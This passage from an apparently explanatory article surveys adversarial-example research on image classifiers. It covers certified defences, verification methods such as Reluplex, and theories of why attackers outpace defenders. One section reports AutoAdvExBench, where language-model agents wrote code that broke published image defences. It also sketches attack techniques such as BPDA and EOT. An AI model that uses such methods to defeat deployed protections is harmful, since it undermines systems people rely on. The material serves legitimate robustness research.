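Some designers have become more open about the role of gradients in their defences. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that training a small CIFAR-10 classifier by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, raised its accuracy under PGD from about 5% to 56%. The paper attributes the gain to disrupted gradients and acknowledges that AutoAttack can find adversarial directions even when gradients are unreliable.

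### AI agents as attackers

If breaking defences now means applying known techniques, a program might be able to do it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 75 implementations of image defences. Of these, 51 were either code released with research papers or reimplementations of published methods, and the other 24 were simplified versions from a self-study course. An AI agent, a language model that can write and run code, received a defence's code and had to produce adversarial versions of 1,000 images. It succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half its original level.

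The agent worked in four stages, based on how human attackers work. The figures are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which performed best on real research code in the first round of tests, in March 2025.

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a working many-step attack | 11 |

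The agent often failed at steps that had no simple differentiable substitute, where Athalye's group had needed BPDA. When the gradients existed but pointed in a useless direction, it never found the right fix. Other failures had more to do with software than robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions it lacked.

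Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences, but only about 13% of the real ones. Some of the defences already had published attacks that the models might have seen in training, but giving an agent the attack paper did not help it much.

Carlini and colleagues published the final version in July 2025. By then, Claude Opus 4 could break 30% of the real defences on its own, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. AI models have improved a great deal since, so these figures probably understate what agents could do by late 2026.

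## Defences with mathematical proofs

Most of the ICLR defences had survived their designers' attacks and then failed against better ones. A certified defence avoids this risk because it comes with a proof that no attack within the budget can change the label. By early 2018 several groups had such proofs for small networks. The best results were on MNIST, at a third of the budget that the MIT group had used there.

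### Testing and verification

*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) distinguishes testing, which runs a model on chosen inputs and looks for failures, from verification, which gives a convincing argument that the model will not misbehave under a very broad range of circumstances. If PGD fools a network on 400 of 10,000 images, the test shows that at least 400 are vulnerable, but a better attack may find more. A security guarantee needs an upper bound on the number of vulnerable images.

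For certified defences, that upper limit is the certified error, which is the share of test images that the network cannot be proved to classify correctly under every perturbation within the budget. The true error under the best possible attack lies between the error under PGD and the certified error.

Goodfellow and Papernot also pointed out that each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image. Nobody can list every image a classifier will receive, and the neighbourhoods are small because people must agree that all the images in each one have the same label.

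### Splitting cases with Reluplex

Most image networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If each unit is fixed as active (positive input) or inactive, the whole network is linear. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can then determine whether any allowed change gives a wrong label the highest logit. But $n$ units have $2^n$ combinations of states, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 units.

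Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, avoided checking most of these combinations. Their algorithm treats each unit's input and output as separate variables that may disagree for a while:

1. Find values that satisfy the linear equations and the limits on the variables.
2. Pick a unit whose output does not match its input, and correct one of the two.
3. If the same unit has needed five corrections, split the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive.
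4. Use the known limits to narrow the ranges of other variables. A unit whose input must be positive, or must be negative, needs no split.
5. Stop when every unit is consistent, which yields an adversarial example, or when every case ends in a contradiction, which proves that none exists.

After splitting on about 10% of the units, the algorithm could often settle all the others by narrowing ranges.

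Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each had five inputs and 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier verifiers that made no simplifying assumptions had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. The running time grew quickly with the size of the allowed change, because a larger change lets more units switch state. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 altered the network's advice, and about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1.

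The group also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. Their prototype used floating-point arithmetic for speed. They monitored the rounding errors but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct answers.

### Checking an attack and a defence

A verifier this slow can still measure how good an attack or a defence is on a very small network. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST network with 72 hidden units and a second version with the MIT group's PGD training. For each of ten digits and each of its nine wrong labels, they found an adversarial image with the Carlini–Wagner attack, then used Reluplex to search for the closest one that exists.

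Under L∞, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network and 81 on the PGD-trained one. In the 35 cases where it finished on both, PGD training raised the average smallest change needed to fool the network from 0.039 (10/255) to 0.165 (42/255). On average, the defence had therefore made the network harder to fool on these digits for any attack, including future ones. But in 7 of the 35 cases, the trained network was easier to fool than the ordinary one.

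The smallest possible changes were on average about 12% smaller than those the Carlini–Wagner attack had found, and in many cases 30% or 40% smaller. Starting the attack from random points hardly helped it find them. These results support fairly well the MIT group's conjecture that gradient attacks come close to the worst case, but they come from only ten digits and a tiny network.

### Replacing each unit with a triangle

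Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, gave up exact answers in return for speed. Their method first computes a range, from $\ell$ to $u$, that contains a unit's input $v$ for every allowed image. If the range includes both negative and positive values, the method replaces the exact output $z = \max(v, 0)$ with three inequalities:

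$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge v, \qquad z \le \frac{u\,(v-\ell)}{u-\ell}$$

On a graph of output against input, these enclose a triangle. If the input $v$ lies between −1 and 3, the upper edge is $3(v+1)/4$, so at $v = 0$ the relaxation allows any output up to 0.75, while the true output is 0.

All the conditions are now linear, so one linear program replaces the $2^n$ cases. It finds the smallest possible difference between the correct logit and a given wrong one. If this minimum is positive for every wrong label, no allowed change to the image can alter the predicted label. Otherwise, there may be a real adversarial example, or the relaxation may have allowed values the network cannot produce.

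The slack accumulates from layer to layer. If a unit in the next layer adds the outputs of four such units, and all four have an input of 0, the next unit's true input is also 0, but the relaxation allows values up to 3. This widens that unit's computed range, which enlarges its triangle. Doubling a range of −1 to 3 to one of −2 to 6 also doubles the largest excess output, from 0.75 to 1.5.

Cruder methods give much looser bounds. Wong and Kolter examined a random network with four hidden layers, in which the allowed changes could move one output only between 1.81 and 1.85. Bounding each unit separately, layer by layer, gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47. The triangles gave nearly the correct range in this case, but their bounds became much looser when ε rose from 0.05 to 0.25.

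### Training on the bound

Solving a linear program for every image and label would take too long. But every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose solutions all give valid bounds on the first, even if they are not the best ones. Wong and Kolter found that a slightly modified form of backpropagation produces such a solution. It multiplies by 1 at units that are always active, by 0 at units that are always inactive, and by $u/(u-\ell)$ at the ambiguous ones, which is 3/4 in the example. The correct logit's lead is then at least

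$$A(x) - \varepsilon \lVert \hat{\nu} \rVert_1 - \sum_{j\ \text{ambiguous}} |\ell_j| \max(\nu_j, 0)$$

Here $A(x)$ is the lead that this linear version of the network gives on the unaltered image, $\hat{\nu}$ is the result of the backward pass at the pixels, and $\nu_j$ is the value of the backward pass at unit $j$. The second term is the most an attacker could gain against a linear function, and the third allows for the slack in the triangles.

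Because this bound is differentiable, the defender can train the network to minimise it directly. The true worst-case loss cannot exceed the bound, whereas it can exceed the loss that PGD training minimises. Training on the bound also favours networks with few ambiguous units, which tightens the bound. In a later count, Wong and Kolter's MNIST network had an average of 121 ambiguous units per image out of 4,804, compared with 546 for a network of the same design trained with PGD.

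 The price was in computation: training took about five hours on one graphics processor, 100 to 1,000 times the cost of ordinary training.

The final version of the paper reports a certified error of 5.82% on MNIST with ε = 0.1 (about 26/255). PGD fooled the network on 4.11% of images, and its error on clean images was 1.80%. An ordinary network of the same design had a clean error of 1.07%, but PGD raised this to 81.68%, and the method could not certify any images for it. On photographs of house numbers, the clean error was 20% and the certified error was above 40%, even at ε = 0.01 (2.6/255). The method could not handle ImageNet because computing the ranges takes at least one pass through the network for every pixel value.

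The same proof can also be used to detect adversarial examples. If the network gives one label to everything within ε of a submitted image, that image cannot be an altered copy, within ε of the original, of an image with a different label. Rejecting all other images therefore catches every adversarial example within ε of its original, a guarantee that none of the detectors Carlini and Wagner broke had. It also rejects some ordinary images.

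### The semidefinite bound

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, developed a different bound at about the same time. Let $f(x)$ be a wrong label's logit minus the correct one's, so that an attack succeeds if it makes $f$ positive. For any allowed image $x'$,

$$f(x') \le f(x) + \varepsilon \max_{\tilde{x}} \lVert \nabla f(\tilde{x}) \rVert_1$$

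where $\tilde{x}$ ranges over all the allowed images. Unlike FGSM, which uses the gradient at $x$ alone, this bound uses the largest gradient anywhere in the budget, so gradient masking cannot lower it.

Finding that largest gradient is hard even for a network with one hidden layer. Raghunathan and colleagues let each unit's slope take any value from 0 to 1, including combinations that no allowed image produces. They then relaxed the problem into a semidefinite program, which searches over matrices instead of lists of numbers and can be solved with standard software. The resulting bound depends only on the weights, so the defender computes it once for each pair of labels. Suppose the bound for 3 and 8 is 20 and ε is 0.1. If an image of a 3 has a logit for 3 that exceeds its logit for 8 by more than 2, no allowed change can make the network label it an 8.

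Their MNIST network had one hidden layer of 500 units and a clean error of 4.2%. At ε = 0.1, its certified error was 35%, and PGD fooled it on about 15% of images. For a fairer comparison, Wong and Kolter trained a network of the same design using their own bound. The table shows both networks at ε = 0.1.

| Network trained on | Error under PGD | Semidefinite bound | Linear-programming bound |
|---|---|---|---|
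| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound was almost useless on the network trained for the other, even though both networks resisted PGD fairly well, so failure to certify a network is poor evidence that it is vulnerable. Later that year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced a tighter semidefinite bound that works for ReLU networks of any depth. It gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without it.

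### How far the bounds were from the truth

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, returned to exact verification and made it 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They gave each ambiguous unit a switch $b$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge v, \qquad z \le v - \ell(1-b), \qquad z \le u\,b$$

For the unit with a range of −1 to 3, an input of 0 gives $z \le 1-b$ and $z \le 3b$. Both settings of the switch, $b=0$ and $b=1$, force the output to 0, the correct value. If $b$ could be 1/4, the output could reach 0.75, the same maximum error that Wong and Kolter's triangle allows at this input.

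The count of ambiguous units given above also comes from Tjeng and colleagues. The table shows their results for MNIST at ε = 0.1, which differ slightly from those in the original papers. A range in the last column means the verifier ran out of time on some images.

| Training | Hidden units | Clean error | Error under PGD | Earlier certified error | True worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
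| Linear-programming bound | 4,804 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 5.82% | 4.38% |
| PGD | 4,804 | 0.96% | 4.10% | none | 4.21% to 7.21% |
| Semidefinite bound | 500 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 34.77% | 14.36% to 30.81% |

Of the 10,000 images, PGD missed only 27 on which an attack could succeed against the first network. The PGD-trained network was about as robust to PGD and more accurate on clean images, but verifying it took 136 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 for the first.

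Certified training lowered accuracy much more at larger budgets. With ε = 0.3 (77/255), a network of the first design had a clean error of 11.40% and a true worst-case error of 25.79%. The MIT group's larger network had errors of 1.2% on clean images and 10.7% under its strongest PGD attack, but the second figure was not a proven bound. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (0.031), a certified network with 107,496 units misclassified 72.93% of clean images and at most 77.60% under any attack. The MIT group's uncertified network misclassified 12.7% of clean images and 54.2% under attack, so it did better under attack than the certified network did on clean images.

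### A guarantee about shifted data

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, limited the attacker's average change instead of the change to each image. Their attacker may shift the whole distribution of the data, as long as the average squared L2 distance is at most ρ. With ρ = 0.04, the attacker could move every image by 0.2, or move one image in a hundred by 2 and leave the rest alone. For any price γ per unit of squared distance, the average loss after the worst such shift is at most

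$$\gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x'}\big[J(x', y_i) - \gamma \lVert x' - x_i \rVert_2^2\big] + \text{a statistical error term}$$

If the loss is smooth and γ is high enough, the expression in square brackets has a single peak, so simple gradient steps find the true maximum. This removes the main gap in the argument for PGD training, which is that the attack may stop at a local maximum. But the method requires smooth units in place of ReLUs, and with a high γ it protects well only against small shifts.

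Sinha and colleagues trained an MNIST network with three convolutional layers and a clean error of at most 1%. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, far less than Wong and Kolter's method took. They warned that the statistical error term in their guarantee may be too large for security-critical uses, and they left it out when they plotted the guarantee. The guarantee limits the average loss, not the number of mistakes, and Wong and Kolter saw no clear way to translate it into one for a fixed ε, so the method has no certified error to compare with those of the other defences.

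### Randomised smoothing

The methods of 2017 had to follow the allowed changes through every layer, which kept them to small networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) took a different approach that treats the network as a black box and so works at the scale of ImageNet. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of the noisy copies, so it cannot alter the vote by much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least $p$, no change smaller than

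$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in L2 distance can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 84%, the radius is about 0.5.

The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because the defender estimates $p$ from a sample. Classifying one image also takes many passes through the network. The guarantee suits L2 better than L∞. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the MIT group's limit, produces an L2 change of 1.74, far more than a radius of 0.5 covers.

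*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the randomized smoothing guarantee beyond Gaussian noise and applies it to attackers who change labels in the training data rather than images. Work on exact verification has also continued, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a Reluplex-based framework for convolutional networks.

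## Why attackers stayed ahead

Attackers broke most of the defences of 2017, but training against many-step attacks and training that came with a mathematical proof of robustness both withstood attacks within their stated limits. The table compares the nine contests between attack and defence.

| Defence | Tested against | What broke it | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | JSMA and FGSM | The Carlini–Wagner attack and transferred images | Almost nothing |
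| One-step adversarial training on ImageNet | One-step attacks | Many-step attacks, or a random step before the gradient | Resistance to one-step attacks and, with ensemble training, to many transferred images |
| Keeping the weights secret | Attacks that need the gradient | Substitute networks, transfer and repeated queries | A higher cost for the attacker, above all when the label must be a chosen one |
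| Ten detectors | Mostly attacks that ignored the detector | Attacks on the classifier and detector together | Some protection from switching off random neurons |
| PGD training at MIT | PGD, the Carlini–Wagner loss, transfer and public contests | Only changes outside the stated budget or distance | The claimed L∞ robustness |
| Changes of distance and angle | Attacks optimised for a single view | Attacks optimised over many views | The difficulty of hiding a sign from a commercial car |
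| Leading NIPS 2017 defences | Attackers who had not seen them | White-box attacks on the whole defence | High average accuracy against attackers who do not know the defence |
| Nine ICLR 2018 defences | For seven of them, attacks that the design itself hindered | BPDA, EOT and reparameterisation | Two forms of adversarial training and part of Defense-GAN |
| Certified defences | PGD, plus a proof that covers every attack | Nothing within the budget | The guarantee, for small networks and small budgets |

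PGD training and the certified defences aimed at the worst change anywhere within the budget. Most of the others blocked particular attacks.

### The explanation of February 2017

Before most of these contests took place, Goodfellow and Papernot explained in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* why defenders were losing.

Part of Goodfellow and Papernot's explanation was mathematical. An attacker searches for a change that produces a wrong label, which for a neural network is a non-convex problem. A convex problem has a single valley, so any search that keeps going downhill ends at the lowest point, and theory can describe that point. A network's loss has many peaks and valleys, and the two researchers knew of no good tools for describing where an attack would end. Defenders therefore could not prove that they had ruled out a given set of adversarial examples.

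Non-convexity hinders attackers too, but much less. Reluplex showed that the changes found by the Carlini–Wagner attack were on average about 12% larger than the smallest possible, but the resulting images still fooled the network. The certified defences also support this explanation. Their designers got their proofs by replacing the non-convex problem with a convex one, such as a linear program, but the resulting bounds were loose.

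Goodfellow and Papernot also argued that a secure model must give good answers for every possible input, whereas models usually work well on only a tiny share of them. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows up to about $10^{3780}$ altered copies of one image. Papernot and colleagues had already pointed out in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that the usual guarantees of learning theory limit a model's average loss on data like its training data. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on a test and still mislabel many inputs that rarely occur by chance, and attackers look for those inputs.

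This explains well why high test accuracy gave no protection, but it cannot fully explain why attackers stayed ahead. For about 94% of MNIST test digits, Wong and Kolter's network provably gave the right label to every allowed alteration of the digit, so a model can correctly classify an enormous set of inputs without seeing them all.

The remaining reason fits the table best. Goodfellow and Papernot wrote that the defences that worked at all were not adaptive. They compared them to whack-a-mole, because each closed some vulnerabilities and left others open. In a post they wrote with colleagues the same month, OpenAI said the same of every strategy it had tested. Distillation, one-step training, the detectors, the NIPS winners and seven of the ICLR defences all failed once attackers took account of them. Goodfellow and Papernot suggested differential privacy as a better model. It protects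 training data with a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows, and certified defences offer that kind of guarantee for images.

### One success against every possible attack

A claim of robustness covers every altered image within the attacker's budget, so a single misclassified one refutes it for the original image, and anyone can check the result by running the classifier. Failed attacks, however many, do not prove the claim. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 defences that three papers had shown to be weaker than reported. They expected such "cycles of falsification" to continue, because measuring worst-case robustness exactly is NP-hard. By 2025, adaptive attacks had bypassed more than 50 published defences, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More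 Measurable Objectives*.

Despite this asymmetry, attack papers were not always right. A bug caused the first attack on "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" to exceed its budget tenfold, and Xu's group made an attack on feature squeezing less effective by choosing a stricter threshold. But in both cases the dispute was about how badly the defence had failed.

Goodfellow observed that the order of moves also favoured attackers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues suggested that some of the ten detectors might still be useful if the attacker had to move first, because the defender would only have to react to known attacks. In academic papers, the defender moves first by publishing a fixed model, and attackers have as long as they like to respond. The winning NIPS defence did well while neither side saw the other's final programs, but failed once other researchers could study it.

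Acting after the defender does not guarantee an attacker success, however. MIT's MNIST network lost little further accuracy in almost four years of attacks by people who had its weights.

Many defenders also tested against attacks that were too weak. Gilmer and Adams's group used the term "hardness inversion" for results in which a defence seems to do better against a more powerful attacker. In Kurakin's ImageNet results, with perturbations of up to 16/255, the adversarially trained network classified 23.2% of images correctly when any wrong label counted as a success for the many-step attack, but only 1.5% when the attack targeted the least likely label. An attacker who accepts any wrong label could have used the targeted attack, so the higher accuracy was due to a weakness in the attack.

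### Small images and expensive training

MNIST made several defences look better than they were. One detector identified adversarial images by border pixels of a kind that ordinary photographs do not have, and Defense-GAN had partial success only on MNIST. In September 2017, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy* (Goodfellow, 2017) could cite one open success, the MIT network on MNIST, which white-box attacks had fooled on at most 12% of images. At a NIPS workshop that December, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, 2017) reported an improvement on MNIST and added, "Please quit caring about MNIST".

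Adversarial training with PGD, the one empirical defence that worked, also required the most computation. The defender had to run a many-step attack on every training image in every pass through the data, while an attacker had to run it only once per image. This limited the method to small images in 2017.

Weak tests explain why so many claims of robustness failed, but not why even the best defences were only partly effective. The MIT group trained its network against a strong attack and tested it thoroughly, yet the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. In 2018 and 2019, several groups proposed that robustness is inherently hard to achieve.

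### High-dimensional geometry

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues replaced photographs with a task they could analyse completely. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must predict which sphere a point is on.

A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes when tested on 20 million more. PGD still found misclassified points on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

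The explanation is that in many dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. Even if all the errors sit together in a cap around one pole, which is the best arrangement for the defender, the edge of the cap comes near the equator and therefore near most points. If a model has accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

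$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 500 dimensions and 99% accuracy, this distance is 0.10. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, only about doubles it, to 0.21. The result applies to any model that makes some errors, whatever its design. Detectors would also fail, because adversarial errors on this dataset are no different from other errors.

The theorem assumes that the data cover a sphere evenly, but images don't. Gilmer and Metz's group tested how much this matters by constructing an imaginary set of errors for MNIST that covered 1% of the data but lay 6.59 from the average digit. For a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. Geometry therefore allows far more robustness on MNIST than ordinary networks have, and PGD training had already achieved some of that extra robustness.

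Even on the spheres, the errors are avoidable. A simpler network with a form suited to the task learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data. With a million examples, it still made no errors on random test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were wrong, which PGD could exploit. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

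*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) calls the question in its title ill-posed. Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the distance measure, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) extends the geometric argument to convolutional networks with random weights, so it offers little evidence about what training can achieve.

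### The need for more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) asked how many training examples a robust classifier needs. Their main model has two classes of points in $d$ dimensions, scattered around opposite centres. Each coordinate of a centre is about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate is much larger, of order $d^{1/4}$.

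A linear classifier that takes a single labelled example as its weights can still get 99% of new points right, because the noise mostly cancels over many coordinates. But the attacker can exploit the noise in the weights. The correct class typically leads by about $d$, and moving every coordinate by ε reduces the lead by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, or about $\varepsilon d \cdot d^{1/4}$. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so the lead survives, up to constant factors, if

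$$\frac{\varepsilon\, d^{5/4}}{\sqrt{n}} \le d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

Schmidt's group proved a lower bound on the number of training examples that any learning method needs to become robust. For a fixed perturbation size ε, this number grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$, where d is the number of input values. $\sqrt{d}$ is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 518 for an Inception v3 input.

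A second model of the data, in which every coordinate is +1 or −1, helps explain the results on MNIST. Linear classifiers need many more examples to be robust under this model too, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 removes any small change and needs no extra data. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues added a similar threshold to an ordinary MNIST network, the network became nearly as robust at ε = 0.1 (about 26/255) as the best networks of the time.

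The theorem applies to simple clouds of points, not photographs, so it cannot be used to calculate how much data CIFAR-10 requires. Others also questioned how serious the requirement is. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) points out that the extra factor is at most $\sqrt{d}$, and proposes that the obstacle may instead be the computation needed to learn a robust classifier. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that much of the extra data can be unlabelled, because a network can learn to give the same answer to an image and its altered copy without knowing the right answer. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that in similar models, more data can at first widen the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary classifiers.

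Experiments since then favour Schmidt's group, because much of the later gain in robustness on CIFAR-10 came from generated training images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise to new images, and stresses the amount of training data.

### Robustness against accuracy

More data would not help if robustness and accuracy conflict. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a constructed task in which they do. The correct label is +1 or −1, and one feature matches it 95% of the time. The other $d$ features are weak, each equal to the label times a small number η plus random noise of standard deviation 1.

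With $d$ = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can move each feature by 2η = 0.06 can turn an average of +0.03 into −0.03, which makes a classifier that uses this average wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so the same attack hardly changes it, and a classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attacker.

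Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier for this task with an error rate of at most δ on unaltered data has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where $p$ is the reliability of the strong feature. With $p$ = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate can have at most 19% robust accuracy. Unlimited data would not change this, because the conflict is in the task itself.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gave the best reply, that real image classes do not overlap in this way. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images with different labels are 0.212 apart in L∞ distance (54/255), almost seven times the usual budget of 8/255. The paper's other three datasets gave similar results once a few duplicated or very noisy images were set aside.

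If classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest class is both robust and perfectly accurate. A change of less than $r$ leaves an image closer to its own class than to any other, so its label stays the same. Yang's group concluded that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy.

Their argument proves that such a classifier exists, but using it requires knowing where every possible image of each class lies. The argument also relies on distances between unaltered photographs, and Bartoldson's group later found that attacks within 8/255 sometimes changed an image so much that people no longer gave it the original label. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument, noting that even if a perfect classifier exists, the best current networks may owe some of their accuracy to fragile features that robust training removes.

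In practice, robust networks are still usually less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Bunzel matched 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, and only two of the robust networks were more accurate on clean images, each by about 0.4 percentage points. The ten CIFAR-10 networks most robust against perturbations of up to 8/255 averaged 93.65% on clean images, while the best ordinary network reached 99.5%.

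### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such fragile features in real photographs. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change δ:

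$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful but non-robust feature helps predict the label on unmodified images, but an adversarial perturbation can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, so the network will learn these features too.

In the most striking experiment, the group took a photograph of, say, a dog, altered it slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They built a whole training set this way, with labels that looked wrong to a person, and trained a new network on it. The new network still classified unaltered test images with good accuracy, so the small changes must have contained patterns that really do help to recognise cats.

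Ilyas and colleagues built training images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network responds to. For each original training image, they took an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the original. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with considerable robustness. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

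This theory explains transfer, since networks trained on the same kind of data will learn the same fragile patterns. It does not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas's group acknowledged that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some that use no such features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. The experiments show that fragile features are enough to make a network vulnerable, so removing the bugs alone would not make it safe.

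### Whether tiny changes matter

Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and their colleagues doubted that the contest between attacks and defences had much to do with security. They classified attackers by the inputs each could submit, from images with unnoticeable changes to any input at all, and found no convincing real case in which the change had to be unnoticeable. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to avoid detection, since viewers don't mind, and someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

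The usual distances are also poor measures of what people see. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hard to notice but usually counts as a large change. The group showed how narrow the tested robustness was by attacking MIT's MNIST network with changes that left the digit readable but were not limited to the budget. Altering only the background reduced its accuracy to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle fooled it after a median of six tries, without any knowledge of the weights.

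The simplest attack is to submit unmodified images until the classifier makes a mistake. Robust training makes this attack easier. On CIFAR-10, it would take about 21 tries on average against the MIT group's ordinary wide network, which has a 4.8% error rate, but only about 8 against the PGD-trained one.

Goodfellow disagreed with this last argument in the paper itself. For security, a model's error rate on ordinary images matters less than whether an attacker can easily find its mistakes, repeat them and use them on other models. FGSM images are a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet an attacker needs only one gradient to find them. The right balance between accuracy on ordinary images and resistance to attack depends on how often an attacker is present. Based on figures from Kannan's group, a network trained with logit pairing was a better choice than an undefended one if attacks made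 up at least 7.1% of inputs. Later attacks on logit pairing would raise that threshold.

A broader reply is that small changes test worst-case behaviour under rules anyone can check. An image within a small distance of a labelled photograph should keep its label, so a program can count mistakes without asking people. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of robustness as necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and Athalye's group defended such tests on the same grounds in 2019.

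The dissenters were right that a higher score on small changes does not show that a real system is safer, and they accepted that such changes are worth studying as a problem in machine learning. But their objection does not improve the outlook for defenders, because most of the realistic attackers they describe have more freedom than the ones who were already beating the defences.

### The comparison with cryptography

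Goodfellow and Papernot noted that defenders seem to have the advantage in cryptography, because a sound, correctly implemented algorithm lets people send messages that an eavesdropper cannot read. They thought attackers had the advantage in physical conflict, because building a nuclear bomb is much easier than building a city that can withstand one.

Cryptographers can choose a mathematical problem because it is hard to solve without the key, but the designer of a classifier has to reproduce human judgements about photographs. Secrets also protect a classifier less well than they protect a cipher. Several defences used fresh random numbers somewhat like a key, but attackers got around them with expectation over transformation (EOT).

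Papernot and colleagues had proved a limited result. Suppose an attacker is present with probability $q$ and can raise the loss of even the best model of a given type by at least $\alpha$. Then every model of that type has an expected loss at least $q\alpha$ higher than the best model would have without an attacker, however much data the defender collects. A richer type of model can do better if there is enough data to train it. This is consistent with the MIT group needing larger networks, but the result doesn't establish whether an attacker can find an equally effective attack on the richer model.

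In February 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot considered it unknown whether attackers or defenders would win in the end. Defence might be "a theoretically hopeless endeavor", they wrote, or the best strategy might give defenders the upper hand, as in cryptography. None of the theories that followed settled the question for real images.

### Which reasons still held in 2026

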